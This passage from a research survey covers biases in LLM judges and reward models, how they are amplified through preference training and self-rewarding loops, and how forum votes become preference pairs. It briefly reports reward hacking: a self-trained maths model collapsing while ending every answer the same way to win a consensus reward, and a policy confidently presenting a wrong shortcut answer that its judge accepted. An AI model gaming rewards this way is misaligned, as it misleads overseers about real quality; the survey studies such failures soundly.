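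$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the judge's taste for elaboration. Now add any number to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract the same number from $c$. All the probabilities stay the same. The verdicts therefore can't distinguish a judge that overrates elaborated answers from one that correctly finds them better. Xu and colleagues confirmed that 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$.

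A correction for length relies on the assumption that length and quality are unrelated. On answer pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive, correcting GPT-4o-mini's verdicts for length and formatting raised its agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%, although the researchers used human labels to fit the correction. On real summaries, where people rated longer ones higher, a correction fitted without human labels reduced the share of best summaries found from 52% to 43%. It also slightly worsened results on Nectar, whose GPT-4 rankings favor detailed answers.

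Developers can avoid the assumption by writing the same content at two lengths and having the judge compare the versions. Because the quality is the same, the judge's preference between them reflects its bias about length. Developers can also check the correction against a few trusted labels before using it. In Xu and colleagues' trials, no harmful correction passed this check when it used ten or more labels, but only 59% of the useful ones passed even with 40.

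### Self-preference and authorship labels

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. To separate these explanations, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers from 0 to 10. Each model then compared its own answers with other models' answers that had scored within 0.25 points of them. A win counted only if the judge picked its own answer in both of the orders in which the two were shown. The baseline was how often the judge, given two similarly good answers by other models, picked the one chosen in advance.

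Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. More capable models were not reliably fairer. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

The quality matching is approximate, because the two scoring models' scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the cut-off. The baseline also doesn't remove a judge's preference for a style that it also writes in. This matters more for explaining the bias than for training, since the labels favour that style whatever the cause.

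Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference using material with no writing style. Ten models released in 2025 and 2026 each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and then all ten rated the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models', but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's highly too. After the researchers controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, average self-preference fell to 0.003 points. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions.

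These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues. The average gap across their 20 models is also small, under 2 percentage points, because the positive and negative biases nearly cancel. Self-preference seems to be more a strong trait of particular models than a general tendency, so a developer needs to test the judge it plans to use. A judge can also favour models trained on data it generated, a bias known as preference leakage.

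Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labeled "your own selection" than when attributed to another language model, while its actual source had no significant effect. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. In a second test with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score. The obvious remedy is to leave authorship out of the prompt, but this is difficult when a model reviews and revises its own work.

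Rubrics only partly reduce these biases. Yang and colleagues had the strongly biased judges pick a winner on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the response that won most of these criteria won overall. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Chae and colleagues gave their judges a four-part rubric that described high and low scores, but the labels still changed the judges' ratings.

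### How a small lean grows in training

Reward models tolerate random labelling errors well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench when a quarter of its training labels were random and 75.7% when half were. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that a scaling trend found with clean labels persisted when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, though more comparisons were probably needed to average out the noise. Unlike these simulated errors, real ones cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out.

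A judge's consistent bias doesn't average out across labels. If a judge adds $c$ to the apparent quality of every elaborated answer, a reward model trained on its labels learns quality plus $c$. It will then score an elaborated answer above a better plain one whenever the difference in quality is smaller than $c$. However, a systematic shift in the ratings did little harm in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, perhaps because it rarely changed which answer won.

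Policy training can amplify a judge's bias. As with DPO, the best policy under the usual objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a judge picks the more elaborate of two equally good answers 53% of the time. The reward model learns a reward gap of $\log(0.53/0.47)\approx 0.12$. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the elaborate answer by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. If the SFT model gave elaborate answers half the time, the trained policy would give them 77% of the time. Random errors by the judge would leave the gap at zero and the policy at 50%.

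This calculation assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, which it may not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument about shifts in raters' choices and notes that no one has yet measured the size of the effect in real systems.

Experiments show biases passing through each stage. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data could give a reward model a significant formatting bias. Best-of-N and repeated rounds of DPO then exploited this bias, because changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) traced a bias from preference data to a reward model, which scored the biased answer higher in 76.9% of test pairs, and then to the answers chosen with that reward model.

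A judge's preference can pass to the trained model through labels even when it is unrelated to the text being judged. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model, instructed that it loved cats, served as judge. For each list, the researchers calculated how much more probable it was under this instruction than under a neutral one. They marked the list with the largest difference as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

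When the researchers then asked the student to pick its favourite animal from five, its preference for cats was 5.47 points higher than that of a control model. Swapping the chosen and rejected lists lowered the preference for cats by 7.87 points. The effect was weaker for pandas, and it sometimes grew after a second round of judging and training. The setup favours transfer because the student and judge are the same model and subtracting the neutral score isolates the bias.

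Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that subtraction and used the judge's full score as the reward in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The student picked up the judge's animal preference in 17 of 48 settings. A typical effect changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, too little to noticeably affect which animal the student named. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, so a developer can reduce this risk by choosing an unrelated judge.

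### Social and political bias

A reward model's scores also favour some opinions and stereotypes over others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. She then converted the scores into distributions of opinions and compared these with the real answers of 60 demographic groups.

Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the reward model, but the groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People from the American South with less formal education ranked highest, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Describing a group in the prompt barely improved the match. Most of the data dates from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer reward models.

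A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee less social bias. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and preference-trained policies, partly by asking them to choose between a stereotypical sentence and one that contradicts the stereotype. One leading model, Skywork-8B, looked neutral overall because it chose the stereotypical sentence 51% of the time, but it did so 64% of the time for gender and 43% for race.

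Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to stereotype less by race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not by gender (−0.37, not statistically significant). The correlations for race and religion disappeared when the researchers compared models within the same base-model family, so a reward model's base family predicted its stereotyping better than its benchmark score did. The results also depend on the prompt's wording. One model went from avoiding stereotypes to mildly preferring them when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation.

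Neither study can show how much of the bias comes from synthetic labels, because the reward models differ in base model and size as well as training data. In Elle's study, UltraRM, trained partly on GPT-4's labels, favoured stereotypes on one test, while Beaver, trained on human labels, favoured them on another. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that models trained on partly overlapping data favoured different genders in a pronoun test, which suggests that the labels are not the only cause.

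The evidence for the role of the base model is more direct. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words related to agency, such as personal achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion, or ties between people. The underlying language models already differed in the same way. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training the same base model on the same answers and changing only who ranked them.

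### Combining judges and limiting the damage

Using several judges reduces bias only if their biases differ. In Xu and colleagues' test, some judges favoured the first answer and others the second, so a panel could cancel part of the position bias. But 13 of the 15 favoured elaborated answers at least slightly, and a majority vote would tend to preserve that preference.

Developers can also train a judge to resist misleading features. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a method that adds such features to existing pairs, checks that the better answer is still better, and rewards the judge for picking it. This should work best for biases the developer already knows about.

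Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, instead limit how much a bias can change the scores. They make changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting an answer, and measure how far the judge's scores move. They then pull all scores towards a central value and add random noise. The result carries a guarantee:

$$P\big(\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert>\tau\big)\le\delta$$

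Here $D$ is the original set of answers, $D'$ is the same set after a random change, and $M$ gives the adjusted scores. With $\tau=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the chance that a change moves the scores by more than 0.5 is at most 1%. The proof requires $\tau$ to exceed the typical movement times $\sqrt{2/\delta}$, so at these settings the typical movement must be below about 0.035. This is why the method compresses the scores first.

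In tests with four older judges, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The guarantee covers only measurable biases on one fixed set of answers. It is also less useful for preference pairs than for reporting scores, because compression shrinks an undeserved lead but leaves the same answer ahead, which is what a preference pair records. A high correlation with the original ranking may therefore mean that the ranking has kept its bias.

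## When the same models write, judge and evaluate

A developer can detect a judge's bias in a trained model only if the final evaluation doesn't share that bias. Evaluations often do share it, because the same few strong models write training answers, rank them and grade the results. This overlap takes three forms. A model can train on its own verdicts. A judge can grade a model that was trained to imitate answers from that judge or a related model. A benchmark can use the same judge that ranked the policy's preference pairs, so the policy scores higher for matching that judge's preferences.

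### Judges and their students

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much judges favour their students, meaning models fine-tuned on the judges' own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each model's answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The three original models judged the students against each other on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

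To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with those of the other student's teacher on the same answers. Let $W(i,j)$ be the share of comparisons in which judge $j$ picks the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

where $A_i$ is the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$, and $A_j$ is the average of $W(j,j)$ and $W(j,i)$.

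On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o picked its own Mistral student over Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini picked GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini picked its own student in 63.2% of comparisons and GPT-4o picked it in 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average of 54.05%. The mean of 19.9% and 16.9% gives a score of 18.4%.

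The table shows the scores averaged over both benchmarks, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

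The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it can't show whether both are biased or just one. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge is biased or that both favour the same style. Human labels on 100 questions suggested that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

The researchers then tested weaker connections between judge and student, using Mistral and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. When the first students wrote the training answers for a second set of students, the score was still 19.3% if both sets learned from the same prompts and 22.3% if the prompts differed. Replacing the original judges with close relatives (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) lowered the score to 8.9%, and using the more distant GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro lowered it to 2.8%. Mixing the synthetic answers with human-written ones or with other models' answers also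 lowered the score, but the researchers found no clear threshold below which the bias disappeared.

All these scores come from students that imitated a model's answers. Li and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to synthetic preference data. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between two answers to each prompt, and then ran DPO on the resulting pairs. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. This makes sense because a preference label records only which of two answers won, while imitation exposes the student to the writer's full wording and layout. However, if developers first fine-tune on the chosen answers, and a model related to the judge wrote them, the student is again imitating a related model.

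The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers. GPT-4o picked its student's answer from a pair 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. A small classifier trained for the task could tell which of the three models had taught a student 82.4% of the time. The students' answers therefore carry a clear stylistic trace, which a judge can reward without identifying its source. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, and to 9.8% when the format was neutralized.

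Li and colleagues also tried to correct the bias, using human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly picked the student's answer than wrongly rejected it, a difference they call error bias. Neither telling GPT-4 to be impartial (18.3 points) nor paraphrasing (18.7) reduced the error bias from its initial 17.8. The paraphrasing result seems to conflict with the benefit of rewriting in the earlier test. The best method used a separate set of examples to estimate GPT-4's bias in similar comparisons and adjusted for it, which cut the error bias to 7.3.

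### Benchmarks that share a judge with the training data

In the DPO test, the same models labelled the training pairs and graded the resulting policies, so 5.2% is also an estimate of how much a shared judge distorts a benchmark. This estimate comes from one small policy and one pair of judges, and the distortion could be larger after more training.

Judges often score models trained on output from their own model family. AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all used GPT-4 as their judge, and all ranked models trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models placed an average of 1.33 positions higher in AlpacaEval 2.0 than in Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 favors such models, since the comparison covered only about 40 models and the two rankings differ in many other ways.

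*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a shared model family more carefully. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four, though no judge evaluated its own answers. The study then compared different judges' support for the same family. Yi's answers, for example, got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. The differences for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, averaging 6.7, and controlling for human verdicts did not reduce the effect. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mostly measures quality. By that method, Qwen, the strongest family, looked heavily biased and Yi, the weakest, looked neutral.

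Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) in those answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although the analysis can't show that familiarity caused the effect. An advantage of 6.7 points could change a leaderboard because it is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten that the researchers examined.

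*CoEval* (2026) describes a panel that excludes any judge from the same company as the model under test. A judge can still grade models trained on outputs from its own company's models. For example, the rule would let GPT-4 judge Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations but is not an OpenAI model. A stricter rule would also exclude judges from any company whose models supplied the tested model's training answers or labels, but most developers don't disclose this information.

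### Models that train on their own verdicts

In the extreme case, a single model both writes the answers and judges them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 model-written examples of how to score an answer, which they selected for agreement with human rankings.

The researchers then ran two rounds of self-training. In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model being trained wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 5, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers made a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, then ran DPO on these pairs. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

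| Measure | Before self-training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model got better at both writing and judging, even though the new pairs contained no examples of judging. But most of its skill as a judge came from people. The scoring examples had already raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and self-training added only three points.

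The win rate is harder to interpret, because answers more than doubled in length and the evaluator was another language model. The researchers also preferred the later models' answers in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but this doesn't separate quality from length either. Scores on maths, coding and reasoning rose less than scores on other tasks, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

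Two rounds are too few to show where the gains stop. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this on problems with known answers. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged them, and the researchers discarded those it judged poor. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all 128, so it measures how much the model could gain by learning from the answers it selected.

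On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Part of the first round's improvement came from smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning. The models' answers also became less diverse. After training, a model was more likely to find the right answer within a few attempts, but less likely to find it within many. It had probably learned to avoid rare correct answers that it could not recognize as correct.

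Self-training can also run out of useful pairs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes Meta-Rewarding, a method developed because a judge that stops improving also limits how much the policy can improve.

In this method, the 2024 survey explains, the model also grades its own judgements and trains on those grades, with a separate correction for length. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) identifies another limit, which is that the chosen and rejected answers become more alike over several rounds. DPO learns from the difference between them, so its updates shrink towards zero. The paper proposes taking rejected answers from the original model. This restores the contrast, but it might also teach the policy to avoid the older model's style instead of its mistakes.

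Longer training can do harm when a model's reward comes from its own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter maths model write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those that agreed with the most common answer. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well at its peak as one trained on the true answers. On the third, its accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time because the model had learned the easiest way to make its solutions agree, which was to end nearly all of them with the same answer, whatever the problem.

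A separate judge doesn't rule out such failures. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a policy that, late in training on AI feedback, used an unsound shortcut on a counting problem and presented its wrong answer with great confidence. The judge accepted the answer. The paper's remedy is to train the policy through debate.

### Why repeated selection narrows the output

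Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a simple version of this loop. A model produces several outputs, someone picks one with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the next model trains only on the winners. If the number of outputs to choose from is very large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales. After $t$ rounds,

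$$p_t(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

This is the formula for the best policy under the usual objective, with $\beta=1/t$. More rounds therefore have the same effect as a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the earlier example of a judge that slightly favors elaborate answers, 10 rounds would be equivalent to the penalty used there ($\beta=0.1$), and 50 rounds would raise the share of elaborate answers from half to 99.8%.

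Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises towards its maximum while its variance falls to zero. Each round's gain depends on the remaining variance, so progress slows as the outputs become more alike. Adding real data in every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the original, and the reward still ends higher than it started.

Later work disagrees somewhat about how much real data helps. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes it as only a partial remedy and proposes selecting outputs by several preferences instead of one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) considers users whose tastes drift towards whatever the model produces, and finds that including reference data changes the long-run outcome. Diversity can also be lost without selection. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*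 (2023), a model trained repeatedly on only its own text lost all diversity by the 39th generation, and fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic result in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proving that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But in their analysis, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it, rather than a score based on written criteria. The ideal update then raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales. If that power is 2, an answer that starts at 60% against a single alternative rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not it is correct. The proof therefore concerns the model's self-consistency, which also improved in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment while accuracy collapsed. The usual penalty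 for moving away from a reference model offers little protection here, because each round takes the latest model as its new reference.

### Where new information can come from

It is not obvious how a model can learn anything by labeling its own answers, since processing data can't add information about its source (the data processing inequality). Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the same puzzle arises with human labels. A reward model can lose information from its training pairs but can't add any, yet training a policy with a reward model often works better than training it directly on the pairs. The researchers prove that the two methods should give the same policy under idealized conditions, including that the reward model and the policy can represent the same preferences.

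Experiments on summarization tested several explanations and best supported the idea that ranking text is simpler than writing it. A reward model can learn a simple ranking rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best under some simple rule. The gain comes from using the available information better. This partly answers the charge of circularity, but it assumes that the original labels contain the right information, which is in doubt when a model supplies them.

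Whether ranking answers is easier than writing them also depends on the task and the model. Song and colleagues found that filtering its own answers improved a model's accuracy on trivia questions by less than one percentage point at every model size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. In Sudoku, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, but only the largest models benefited. Qwen 2 72B solved 8.8% of small puzzles, and 25.8% of the solutions it kept after filtering were right, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. These tasks have correct answers, so the results don't show how much filtering helps with qualities such as tact.

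Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, offers a theory for such qualities. Young suggests that a model absorbs human values from its original training text but makes little use of them when it writes, because most of that text has nothing to do with values. A written principle such as "choose the less harmful response" draws on that knowledge more directly. In the theory, each answer is a point in a space, and three directions in that space represent what is truly better ($v^*$), what the model tends to write ($w$) and what the principle makes it prefer as a judge ($v_c$). DPO on the judge's labels changes the writing direction to

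$$w' = w+\frac{1}{\beta}\,v_c$$

If changes are small and answers vary equally in all directions, training helps whenever $v_c$ points at least partly the same way as $v^*$. In Young's example, $v^*=(1,0)$, $w=(0.1,\,0.995)$ and $v_c=(0.95,\,0.31)$. With $\beta=1$, the new direction is $(1.05,\,1.305)$, and its cosine similarity with $v^*$ rises from 0.10 to 0.63. A bad principle with $v_c=(-0.8,\,0.6)$ would lower it to −0.40. Young warns that even a well-meant principle, such as not being preachy, could have this effect.

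The theory explains how self-training could help, but the paper contains no new experiments to show that it does. The theory also assumes that a good principle points almost exactly towards the true values, which is the main point in dispute. Young shows that it fails for qualities with an ideal amount, such as formality or detail, because neither more nor less is always better. A judge's preference for elaboration causes trouble with these same qualities.

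However, the loop rarely runs without outside information. *Constitutional AI* used principles written by people, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that such principles are specific enough to carry some of their designers' preferences into the labels. A judge stronger than the policy also adds knowledge that the policy lacks. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports the criticism that many of the gains from AI feedback come from this difference in strength. The difference can't explain all of the gains, since Lee and colleagues also saw improvements with a judge the same size as the policy. But Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the strength of the judge and shrank with the strength of the model writing the answers.

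Even a little outside information can prevent the worst failures. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse in their experiment by regularly testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping when accuracy peaked. For open-ended answers, the nearest equivalent is a set of fresh human comparisons not used in training.

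## Turning forum votes into preference pairs

Forums hold millions of human judgements that developers didn't have to commission, but few of them are comparisons. A hired annotator reads two answers and picks one, whereas a forum member reads the comments near the top of the page, sees their scores, and votes on some or, usually, none of them. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. To turn these votes into preference pairs, a developer has to assume that readers who saw a 90-point comment and a 40-point comment under the same conditions would prefer the first.

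### Why a higher score can mislead

Older comments have had more time to collect votes. Suppose votes arrive at a steady rate for 24 hours and each voter picks at random among the comments already there. If one comment appears immediately and a second appears six hours later, the first gets 62.5% of the votes even if the two are equally good, because it gets every vote for the first six hours and half of the rest.

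Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, ran a simulation of this kind and compared it with the votes on 3.16 million comments in 11 mental health subreddits (Reddit's topic communities). The real votes favoured early comments even more than the simulation did. GPT-4 rated the comments on seven criteria, such as relevance and empathy, and gave those from the first half hour lower ratings than those from the next half hour. Overall, the correlation between a comment's rank by votes and its rating was only about 0.08. Some of this mismatch may be a difference in taste between GPT-4 and the subreddits' readers.

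Visible scores add to a head start because people tend to follow earlier voters (herding). Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly manipulated ratings on a social news site. Positive manipulation made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%, but users tended to correct negative manipulation.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) tested how a single vote affects later scores on Reddit. A program gave random posts and comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote, then checked their scores four days later, excluding its own vote. One upvote raised the average score of posts by 11% but had no clear effect on the average for comments. One downvote lowered the average by 5% for posts and 37% for comments. A few very high scores dominate these averages, so the exact percentages are uncertain.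 But preference pairs consist of comments, and the downvote result suggests that one early downvote can sometimes turn the better comment into the rejected one.

An answer's position on the page also affects its votes. In August 2009 Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, stopped listing tied answers from oldest to newest and began to shuffle them. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, used this change to separate the effect of position from that of score, and found that even a slightly higher position can raise an answer's chance of getting a vote by up to 30%. They also asked paid workers to pick the best answer to questions from one of the sites, showing them invented scores and sorting the answers by those scores. Workers chose an answer from the top half of the list 58% of the time when there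 were two answers and 68% of the time when there were eight, although which answers appeared there was random.

A live site ranks answers by score, so it is hard to tell whether an answer's score or its position attracts votes. Burghardt and colleagues found that the displayed score had a negligible effect once they controlled for position. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) reached a compatible result on Stack Exchange using instrumental variables, which change an answer's position or early score but affect later votes in no other way. They concluded that ordinary regression overstates the influence of early votes about twofold, understates the influence of position by a factor of up to 1.9, and also understates how much a gold badge next to the author's name helps.

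Longer posts also often win, though this depends on the community. In pairs of short stories from Reddit, the longer story scored higher about 65% of the time, but readers of the news forum in *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) preferred shorter, simpler comments.

### Estimating quality from the order of votes

If a site publishes when each vote arrived, researchers can try to subtract these influences. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, fitted a model to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities, using data up to October 2022. The probability that a vote on an answer is positive is

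$$P(\text{upvote})=\sigma\left(q+\lambda R+\nu L+\frac{\beta}{1+D}\right)$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $R$ is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, $L$ is its relative length and $D$ is its rank on the page, with 1 at the top. The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ measure how much a community follows earlier votes and position. With $\beta=1$, and everything else at zero, a vote would be positive 62% of the time for the top answer and 52% of the time for the tenth. An upvote at the bottom of the page is therefore stronger evidence of quality. In a small test with two answers that each received three upvotes, the model gave a slightly higher quality score to the one that had always been in second place (0.486 against 0.466).

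Voters on mathematics sites tended to follow the majority but paid less attention to position, while voters on computing sites were particularly sensitive to position. Position also strongly influenced voters on politics and philosophy sites, who showed little tendency to follow the majority. A correction fitted to one forum may therefore not suit another.

Nobody knows the true quality of these answers, so the researchers compared their rankings with GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness. In 81% of communities, the corrected ranking matched GPT-4o's ratings more closely than the ranking by votes did. Agreement was still weak; on the politics site, for example, the rank correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.26. A second check against the sentiment of readers' comments gave similar results, but GPT-4o had also scored the sentiment. The results clearly show that the correction moves rankings towards a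 judge model's ratings, but they are weaker evidence that it recovers what readers would have chosen independently.

Reddit publishes only totals, so this method can't work there. Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018), in *GuessTheKarma*, tested how well the totals match people's preferences. Players of their online game saw two images from the same subreddit, without their scores, and chose the one they preferred. Each of the 400 pairs got about 50 judgements. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs. This rose to nearly 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half. There were few such pairs, and image preferences may differ from preferences about advice, but the result supports using only pairs with a large difference in votes.

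### The timing rule

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, accounts for exposure time by including a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. Suppose someone posts comment A under a question at 9:00, someone else posts comment B at 13:00, and a developer collects the scores at 21:00. A has had 12 hours to gather votes and B has had eight, so the pair counts only if B has the higher score.

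| Score of A (9:00) | Score of B (13:00) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | B is chosen, A is rejected |
| 90 | 70 | The pair is discarded |

In the first case, B overtook A despite having four hours less, so extra time can't explain its lead. In the second case, A leads, but it had 12 hours and B had only eight, and B gained more points per hour (8.75 against 7.5). A may well be the better comment, but the scores aren't enough to show it. Dividing them by hours would not be a safe correction, because a thread's traffic changes over the day, so the rule drops the pair.

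Because the rule only ever prefers a later comment to an earlier one, the first comment in a thread can never be the chosen one, however good it is, and the last can never be the rejected one. If early comments tend to be quick replies, a reward model may learn to score lower whatever quick replies have in common. The rule also doesn't correct for herding or position, so a late comment that gets a few lucky upvotes will climb the page and attract more. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, independent votes might produce different labels, and the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

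SHP draws on subreddits where people value answers for their helpfulness, such as those for engineers, cooks and historians. It includes only posts with a score of at least 10 and comments with a score of at least 2, and it excludes comments by moderators and by the person who asked. It also uses at most 50 comments per post, because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, and even 50 comments can form 1,225 pairs about one question.

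A three-billion-parameter model trained on SHP predicted the preferred comment in 72% to 73% of test pairs, and its accuracy on individual subreddits ranged from 65% to 80%. In a test on cooking questions, accuracy improved on most pairs when the creators trained only on pairs where one score was at least twice the other, with no more than five pairs per post, apparently because the discarded pairs had added more noise than information. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange. Developers have since used forum votes on a much larger scale for reward models such as WorldPM.

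### LitBench and the value of filtering

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such filters matter. Its data comes from r/WritingPrompts, where one user posts a story idea and others write the story. These stories are hard for a judge model to compare because two very different ones can both be good and there is no correct answer to check.

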